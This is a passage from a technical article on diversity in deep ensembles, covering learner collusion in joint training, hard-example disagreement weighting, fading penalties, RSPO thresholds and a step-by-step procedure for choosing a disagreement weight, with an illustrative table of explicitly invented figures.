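Developers can also get diversity without a disagreement term by combining different kinds of network. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 of these mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet from independently trained networks. When the members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of one kind of network. But the best ensembles contained the best individual networks, whose predictions were nearly identical, so choosing a weaker network for variety will usually make an ensemble worse.

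### Learner collusion

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared joint training, which sets $\alpha$ to 1, with independent training for eight kinds of network on ImageNet. Independent training was more accurate for all eight, by between 4.2 and 13.6 percentage points, even though joint training minimises exactly the loss on which the developer will judge the ensemble. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, for four of the eight.

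| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.1 | 62.7 |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.6 | 60.8 |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.3 | 42.7 |

SqueezeNet was the least accurate network in the study, yet it lost the most accuracy. Damage to confident, correct predictions alone can't easily explain this, since SqueezeNet presumably makes fewer of them.

Jeffares and colleagues propose that the ensemble members learn errors that cancel out, which they call learner collusion. Suppose the right answer in a regression task is 10 and two members both predict 11. Each has a squared error of 1, and their diversity is zero. If one prediction rises by 5 and the other falls by 5, the members predict 16 and 6. Their average squared error is now 26 and their diversity is 25, but the ensemble still predicts 11, so the extra diversity has not reduced its squared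 error of 1.

The disagreement weight $\alpha$ determines how much the training objective penalises this useless spread. The objective equals the ensemble's loss plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the diversity, which gives the following totals for the example.

| Disagreement weight $\alpha$ | Both members predict 11 | Members predict 16 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | −1.5 |

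Independent training strongly discourages the offsets. At a weight of 1, they don't change the objective, so nothing in it brings the members back together. Above 1, they lower the objective, and larger offsets lower it further. With offsets of 50 instead of 5, the last total falls to −249. Jeffares and colleagues prove that when the weight is above 1, the objective has no lower limit for a broad class of losses, including cross-entropy. With two classifiers, one can give the correct class a probability approaching zero while the other gives it 1. The average member loss then grows without limit, but the ensemble's loss never exceeds 0.693.

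Joint training also weakens the correction that a poor classifier receives. Jeffares and colleagues show that, at $\alpha=1$, the gradient on a member's score for the correct class is $p_i/\bar p$ times its value in independent training, where $p_i$ is the probability the member gives that class and $\bar p$ is the ensemble average. If one of two members gives the correct class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.05, the average is 0.52. The weaker member then gets about a tenth of its usual gradient, while the stronger one gets almost twice its usual gradient. The ensemble can therefore fit the label while some members learn little from the example.

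### Evidence for collusion

The researchers looked for cancelling errors in small networks trained on tabular data for tasks such as predicting the age of shellfish. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0, diversity on the test data stayed low for most of the range, then rose sharply near $\alpha = 1$. It often became much larger than the ensemble's squared error.

They then removed the simplest kind of cancelling error, a constant offset in each member's predictions. This left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically removed about half of the diversity at $\alpha=1$. The rest could be genuine diversity or offsets that vary from one input to another.

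Ensemble members that rely on each other's errors should also fail when some are missing. The researchers randomly removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members before testing. Removing members raised the error sharply when the weight $\alpha$ was near 1 but had little effect at lower weights.

The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training loss and test loss was much larger after joint training than after independent training. During joint training, diversity rose early and the members' own errors fell only later. Both observations are consistent with joint training having increased diversity in an easy way that did not help on new images, but neither shows the cancelling errors directly.

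Collusion doesn't always raise the test error. On a dataset about Facebook posts, diversity rose dramatically but the ensemble's error hardly changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature there carried almost all the useful information, so the ensemble had no real diversity to lose.

The strength of the pressure to disagree may explain why these results differ from the benefit that Abe and colleagues found for networks trained with squared error. In Jeffares's experiments, collusion typically appeared only as $\alpha$ approached 1, and one simple image network had its lowest test loss at an intermediate value. The two groups also used very different networks and data for these tests, which may also have contributed to the difference.

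Jeffares and colleagues tried to prevent collusion by leaving out randomly chosen members at each training step, since an absent member cannot cancel another's errors. Diversity fell, as they had hoped, but each member trained on fewer examples and became less accurate, which removed the benefit.

### Reasoning paths and subjective labels

A disagreement term can act on a model's internal steps as well as on its answers. Dillon (2026) tried this in *Speed is Confidence* with a 7-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles by refining its answer over many steps. Dillon gave the network rearranged versions of the same puzzle and penalised similarity between the paths it took towards a solution. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 48.2%. The penalty made the paths less similar, but the network achieved this by finding worse solutions.

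Two related methods also failed. When Dillon penalised similarity between consecutive steps, each step began to undo the previous one, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. When Dillon instead rewarded three output heads on a shared network for differing, the heads became identical within 1,000 training steps. Starting the network from four different internal states and training only the one that came closest to the right answer raised accuracy from 85.5% to 96.9%, without rewarding disagreement. All of these results come from one kind of network and one kind of puzzle, where each puzzle has a single solution.

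Other tasks have no single right answer. If three people call a post offensive and two do not, an ensemble that is certain either way misrepresents them. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, from July 2026, studies four sets of texts that people labelled for abuse, misogyny, hate speech or offensiveness. The researchers trained the ensemble members and froze them, then learned how many to use and how much weight to give each. The objective for this second step included a term that could either reward or penalise disagreement.

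The choice mattered most for a collection of posts about Brexit, where non-hateful posts outnumbered hateful ones by about ten to one. The table shows the cross-entropy between the ensemble's predictions and the annotators' labels, where lower is better. Each row uses a different way of computing the label loss while learning the weights.

| Label loss computed on | Rewarding disagreement | Penalising disagreement |
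|---|---|---|
| One member drawn at random | 0.347 | 0.449 |
| The averaged prediction | 0.662 | 0.374 |
| Each member separately | 0.460 | 0.349 |

On the other three datasets, choosing between rewarding and penalising disagreement changed the cross-entropy by at most 0.07. The researchers conclude that a developer should reward disagreement when annotators read a text differently, and penalise it when the variation comes from something else, such as too few examples of one class. The table only partly supports this, because the better choice for the same posts and annotators also depended on how the researchers computed the loss. The test set also had only 168 posts. The method does not distinguish between the two sources of variation, so the developer has to test both options on labelled data to choose between them.

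### Do these results count against D-BAT and DivDis?

Most of these experiments test whether an ensemble does better on data like its training data, but D-BAT and DivDis are designed to do better on data where a familiar cue no longer works. Pagliardini and colleagues' D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones on familiar CIFAR-10 classes, but this loss in accuracy is acceptable if the cue might fail.

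Lee and colleagues do not expect DivDis to find diverse heads when only one function achieves a low training loss. A poor second head also does no harm once the developer has chosen the better one, though it would still affect the predictions of an averaged ensemble.

Stronger members do not make up for a lack of diversity when they all rely on the same failing cue. On the Waterbirds task, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached only 34.8%. DivDis helps more when the new data differ more from the training data. On the digit and vehicle dominoes, it exceeded 75% accuracy when the digit always matched the vehicle in training, while ordinary training stayed at chance level. The difference shrank as Lee and colleagues added more mismatched pairs to the training data, and largely disappeared once the training and test data had the same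 mixture.

Abe and colleagues also tested their diversity-trained CIFAR-10 ensembles on shifted data, and again found that encouraging disagreement harmed large networks. But the shifted data were CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs chosen to resemble the original test set. The features that identify a cat or a truck in CIFAR-10 still work there, so a second solution would help little. The group also ran tests on more heavily altered images, including blurred and noisy ones, but only with networks trained independently, without a disagreement term. Those tests show that strong members are a better choice than varied ones for such images.

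None of these tests includes a cue that predicts the labels in training but fails later, and none gives the ensemble members separate inputs on which to disagree. Abe and colleagues list D-BAT and DivDis among the methods that outperform ordinary ensembles, but note that both need extra data. Their results are a good reason not to add a disagreement term when the new data closely resemble the training data, but they don't show what happens when the background stops matching the bird.

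## How can the damage to the main model be limited?

A disagreement term damages the main model when it penalises correct answers more strongly than the label loss rewards them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by choosing more carefully which inputs the term applies to, weakening it once the models differ, or replacing it with a required minimum difference between the models. A developer can also accept some damage and keep using the original model.

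### Disagreeing on hard examples

Disagreement is safest on inputs that the existing models get wrong. Identifying these inputs requires labels, so *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) trains several models together on a single labelled dataset and makes them disagree mainly on its hard examples.

For each batch, the method averages the models' raw scores and computes the label loss $\ell_i$ of this combined prediction on every example. With $\bar\ell$ as the average loss in the batch, each example gets the weight

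$$w_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\bar\ell^{\,2}}.$$

The method multiplies D-BAT's agreement loss on the example by this weight and by an overall disagreement weight. The models still train on the example's label. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, the average is 0.5 and the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 6.4, so the hardest example counts 16 times as much as either of the two easiest.

The average weight in a batch is 1 divided by the average loss, so disagreement has little influence early in training, when mistakes are a poor guide to which examples are hard. A model that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9, which gives an average weight of 0.14. However, the weights have no upper limit. If the average loss falls to 0.05, the average weight rises to 20, and training pushes strongly for disagreement even on easy examples.

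Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, training only the last two layers of a pretrained vision transformer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the models' combined predictions. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions, and the last column uses heavily corrupted photographs. The D-BAT models were trained together, with ImageNet-A as their disagreement data.

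| Models | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Heavily corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 38.5 |
| Five with D-BAT | 85.1 | 37.8 | 45.2 | 40.3 |
| Five with hard examples | 85.3 | 42.4 | 48.1 | 40.6 |
| Fifty with hard examples | 83.7 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 39.4 |

With five models, accuracy rose by 4.5 points on ImageNet-A and fell hardly at all on ordinary photographs. With fifty, it rose much more on ImageNet-A but fell by 1.7 points on ordinary photographs.

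Most of these gains probably did not come from the hard examples. To save time, the researchers computed the disagreement term for only two randomly chosen models in each batch. When they used all five, accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the same as with D-BAT. They also noticed that the random choice sometimes made the models more diverse even without a disagreement term.

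A simpler version gave similar accuracy, 85.2% on ordinary photographs and 42.4% on ImageNet-A. The researchers selected the 18,002 training images on which a pretrained classifier's confidence was below 0.2. They then trained five models to disagree on those images and to fit the labels on all the others, so the disagreement term and the label loss never conflicted on the same image.

Waterbirds provides better evidence for the hard-example weights, because the researchers used every model in every batch on that dataset. The combined prediction of four models had a worst-group accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary training and 78.3% for both D-BAT and DivDis. The hard examples probably include the 5% of birds on the wrong background. Like Just Train Twice, the method would have no such examples to find if the background always matched the bird.

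The same method can also ruin a classifier's accuracy. Rubinstein and colleagues used disagreement between the models to detect unfamiliar images, and their best detectors were not their most accurate classifiers. The best detector of slightly corrupted photographs gave the corrupted image the higher uncertainty score 68.1% of the time, compared with 59.9% for D-BAT. However, its five models gave five different answers to essentially every ordinary photograph, and their combined prediction was right on only 1.0% of them. The ensemble that best detected photographs of unfamiliar classes was still 82.9% accurate, but its detection score was only slightly higher than D-BAT's (97.7% against 97.1% on one collection). The strength of the disagreement term therefore still needs to be controlled, even with hard examples.

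### Penalties that fade

Another approach is to penalise similarity strongly at first and stop once the models differ enough. Wabartha, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Black Swan Events in Deep Learning with Diversely Extrapolated Neural Networks*, train each new model against one frozen reference model. If $d$ is the distance between the two models' outputs on an input, the penalty is

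$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The developer chooses $\sigma$, which determines how much difference is enough. The penalty is 1 for identical outputs, 0.61 at a distance of $\sigma$ and 0.01 at $3\sigma$. The penalty pushes the main model's output most strongly at a distance of $\sigma$, and only about 5% as strongly at $3\sigma$.

This shape also limits the damage on the training data. A main model that copied the reference would have a total loss equal to the reference's label loss plus a penalty of $\alpha$, the disagreement weight. The best main model's total loss is no higher, so its average label loss can exceed the reference's by at most $\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the reference fits the labels perfectly, the best main model misclassifies at most about 7% of the training examples, because each misclassified example has a label loss of at least 0.693.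 D-BAT's loss gives no such guarantee, because it is infinite for a copy of a reference that is certain of its answers.

However, the penalty can fade even when both models predict the same class. For classifiers, Wabartha and colleagues define $d$ as the cross-entropy of the reference's prediction with the main model's, minus the entropy of the main model's prediction. If the reference gives "camel" a probability of 0.95 and the main model gives it 0.99, $d$ is 0.184, which reduces the penalty to about 0.001 when $\sigma=0.05$. If the main model splits its probability evenly between the classes, $d$ is zero whatever the reference predicts, so the penalty is as large as it would be for an exact copy of the reference.

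In their test on handwritten digits, the researchers used pictures of clothing as disagreement data. The resulting ensemble classified 98.7% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 98.6% for an ordinary ensemble. On pictures of letters, each network was extremely confident (average entropy 0.04), but the networks disagreed so often that their averaged prediction had an entropy of 1.56. The accuracy result is encouraging, but clothing has no correct digit label, so this test could not show what happens when the reference model is right on the disagreement data.

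A fading penalty still needs a suitable weight. In a second experiment, networks learned to control a robot arm reaching for a red sphere, with green spheres as disagreement data. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 made the ensemble more uncertain about unfamiliar blue spheres, as intended, but also about the familiar red ones. The researchers chose the weight and $\sigma$ by cross-validation, which required a dataset separate from the training and disagreement data.

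*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) adapts this penalty to robotics. It uses an ensemble of critics, which are networks that predict how much reward a robot will collect. On data from simulators with altered physics, the method pushes each critic away from the value it would normally learn to predict, rather than away from a frozen reference. Disagreement between the critics then indicates that a robot may face conditions its training has not prepared it for.

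Danesh and colleagues continually adjust the weight to keep the penalty at about 10% of the total loss. This stops the penalty from overwhelming the main task, but it could also stop the penalty from fading. If the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while the main loss stays the same, the rule multiplies the weight by 100. A developer who wants the penalty to fade should therefore set a maximum weight, or use the 10% rule only to choose the initial weight.

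The researchers used the critics to decide when a four-legged robot was ready for deployment. After training with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the critics' disagreement on data from the real robot was above the limit. After further training with changes of up to 3 kg, it fell below the limit. The robot then completed one-minute walks on three surfaces while carrying a 3 kg load. This supports the warning system but does not test whether 10% is a good share for the penalty.

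### A threshold in place of a penalty

Even a small penalty can change which solution is best for the main model. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022) instead requires a minimum difference from earlier solutions and then optimises only the original task. The paper uses reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action.

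The method, RSPO, trains one policy at a time and freezes the earlier ones as references. After each game, it calculates how unlikely the new policy's actions would have been under each reference:

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the reference chooses action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If the sum reaches the threshold for every reference, the new policy learns from the game's ordinary rewards. If not, RSPO ignores those rewards and rewards the policy only for choosing actions that are unlikely under the references it resembles too closely.

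Suppose the threshold is 5 and a game has ten moves. If the reference would have chosen each move with probability 0.9, the negative log-probabilities sum to 1.05, so the policy is rewarded only for being different. If each probability was 0.5, they sum to 6.93 and the ordinary rewards count. Once every game exceeds the threshold, the disagreement reward disappears and the policy trains only on the task.

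Averaged over games, the sum is the cross-entropy between the new policy and the reference. Zhou and colleagues chose it over KL divergence because maximising KL divergence also rewards certainty, and a policy that always takes the same actions explores too little. The new policy is the first argument of the cross-entropy because this order always pushes it towards actions that are unlikely under the reference.

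The threshold also needs tuning. Zhou and colleagues set it to a multiple of the score that random play gets against the same reference, and recommend starting with a multiple of 1. The share of games that pass should drop early in training and then rise quickly to 100%. The developer should lower the multiple if too few games pass at first, and raise it if nearly all pass from the start.

Zhou and colleagues compared the switch with an ordinary bonus for being different. In a navigation task, the smallest of four targets gave the highest reward. RSPO learned to reach it, but the version with the bonus found nothing better than the second-largest target. They also trained a group of policies simultaneously, using the bonus at seven weights from 0.001 to 1. Training converged only at the lowest weight.

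On a difficult map in the strategy game StarCraft II, RSPO found six visibly different winning strategies in six rounds, with a median win rate of 98.4%. In the simulated walking tasks below, later policies often performed worse. The table gives average rewards over three runs. The first policy in each row had no reference to differ from, so its reward shows what ordinary training achieved.

| Simulated body | First policy | Second policy | Fifth policy |
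|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 2,343 | 1,790 | 1,194 |
| Hopper | 1,741 | 1,690 | 841 |
| Walker | 1,668 | 1,627 | 1,040 |
| Humanoid | 3,146 | 3,148 | 2,707 |

The second policy did nearly as well as the first for three of the four bodies, and the Half-Cheetah results varied widely between runs. By the fifth policy, the reward had fallen by 14% to 52%. A threshold lets training focus on the task once a policy is different enough, but it doesn't help when no good alternatives remain.

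In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) limit which behaviours may differ, because a robot that rolls on the ground instead of walking is different but may be useless. For each earlier policy, they train a model to predict its actions from the robot's state before and after each action, leaving out information about the legs. A new policy gets a bonus for actions that are unlikely under this model. Many actions are compatible with the model's input because it omits the leg movements, so the policies have most room to differ in how they move the legs. In the Walker task, the method found several ways of hopping with no significant loss of performance, even though it uses a bonus instead of a threshold.

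A developer could also put the threshold on the main task. *How to Fill the Optimum Set?* (2022) calls this "harmless diversity". It considers only solutions with the lowest possible main loss and spreads them out by penalising small distances between them. For a classifier, this would protect the fit to the training labels but not accuracy on new pictures, because a model can fit those labels and still fail on new pictures.

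The lack of labels is also the main obstacle to using RSPO's rule for classifiers. In a game, the rewards show whether a new strategy works in the situations where it differs from the old ones, but an unlabelled picture doesn't show whether a new prediction is correct. A developer could switch off the disagreement term once the disagreement rate reached a target, but this would limit only the number of disagreements, not how many of them were mistakes.

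### Keeping the original model in use

A damaged main model does little harm if nobody relies on its predictions. In the Detectron, for example, Ginsberg and colleagues leave the deployed model unchanged and use the disagreeing models only to test new data. The ImageNet ensemble with an accuracy of 1.0% could likewise be used as a detector alongside an ordinary classifier.

Sharing part of the network gives the main model partial protection and takes less computation. For example, the satellite-image method in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* lets the disagreement term change only the heads. Rubinstein and colleagues found that training two layers instead of one hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs (85.3% versus 85.2%), but raised the score for detecting one collection of unfamiliar images from 92.8% to 94.1%. Restricting the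 disagreement term to a smaller part of the network may therefore make the models less diverse.

If the aim is a better classifier, the developer can replace the reference model only if the main model does better on labelled examples from the new setting. Lee and colleagues choose between heads in this way, using a few labels.

### A procedure for setting the disagreement weight

These results suggest the following procedure for a main model trained against a frozen reference. None of the studies tested all the steps together.

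| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Label a random sample of the disagreement data and measure the reference's accuracy | Benoit and colleagues showed that this accuracy matters; using an estimate of it to set a target is an inference |
| 2. Choose a target disagreement rate no higher than the reference's error rate | Inference from the accuracy ceiling |
| 3. Start with a very small disagreement weight | Tested in the Detectron |
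| 4. Raise the weight in steps until the models reach the target | Several studies compared weights; stopping at a target rate is an inference |
| 5. Stop earlier if accuracy on held-out training-type data falls | Tested in the Detectron, with a limit of 5% |
| 6. Keep the reference, and compare the two models on labelled disagreements | Tested by Lee and colleagues for choosing between heads |

Suppose a developer labels 100 random pictures from the disagreement data of a two-class task, and the reference is right on 85. The reference's estimated error rate on that data is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 23%. If the developer labelled only 20 pictures and the reference was right on 17, the interval would run from about 5% to 36%, which is too wide to be much help.

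To stay within the accuracy ceiling, the developer could aim for the lower end of the interval, 9%, and treat 15% as the maximum. There is some independent evidence that moderate disagreement works best. *NeuroTrails* (2025) varied how much of a network to split into separate heads. The heads disagreed on 14.6% of test inputs in the most accurate design, and on up to 16.0% in less accurate ones. That difference is small and there was no fixed reference model, so 14.6% is not a target for other tasks.

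The developer can set the initial weight $\alpha$ using the Detectron's rule that disagreeing with the reference on every disagreement input should count for less than getting one training label right. The general objective averages each loss over its own dataset, so the rule gives an $\alpha$ of about 1 divided by the number of training examples, or 0.00002 for 50,000 examples. This is a cautious starting point, although the best weight for D-BAT was sometimes smaller.

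The developer then trains a new main model at each of several weights, each ten times the previous one. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) instead changes the weight during training, using several schedules. It also rescales the penalty so that a given weight has the same effect whatever the batch size and number of models. If the developer trains an ensemble jointly on its own labelled data, the weight on diversity should not exceed 1, because Jeffares and colleagues showed that above 1 the objective has no lower limit.

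Starting with a low disagreement weight may also help the main model disagree where the reference model is wrong. When Ginsberg and colleagues trained the Detectron's successive models on small photographs, the original classifier was more accurate on the pictures where none of those models had yet disagreed with it, so the earliest disagreements tended to be on its mistakes. They kept the weight fixed, so this is only indirect support for raising it in steps.

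The table uses invented figures to show how the search might go. The developer measures the disagreement rate on unlabelled pictures left out of training, because the main model can memorise the ones used in training.

| Disagreement weight | Disagreement rate | Held-out accuracy | Held-out label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 95.0% | 0.16 |
| 0.00002 | 3% | 95.1% | 0.16 |
| 0.0002 | 5% | 95.0% | 0.16 |
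| 0.002 | 10% | 94.7% | 0.17 |
| 0.02 | 31% | 90.8% | 0.29 |

The developer would keep the model trained with a weight of 0.002. The next weight raises the disagreement rate far above the maximum and lowers accuracy by about four points. That drop would still be within the Detectron's 5% limit, but that limit was meant for models used only to test data. A limit of one point is more sensible for a model that might replace the reference. With 2,000 held-out examples, one point is about twice the standard error. Tracking the label loss also helps, because it can reveal falling confidence before any predictions change.

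A main model with good held-out accuracy may still rely on the dataset shortcut described earlier, so the developer labels 16 pictures chosen at random from those in the new setting on which it and the reference disagree. If the two models were equally accurate on this two-class task, the main model would be right on 12 or more of the 16 only about 4% of the time. A score of 12 would suggest that the main model corrects three of the reference's errors for every new one it makes, which at a disagreement rate of 10% would raise accuracy from 85% to about 90%. If it scores 8 or lower, the developer keeps the reference. If it scores 9 to 11, the developer labels more pictures.
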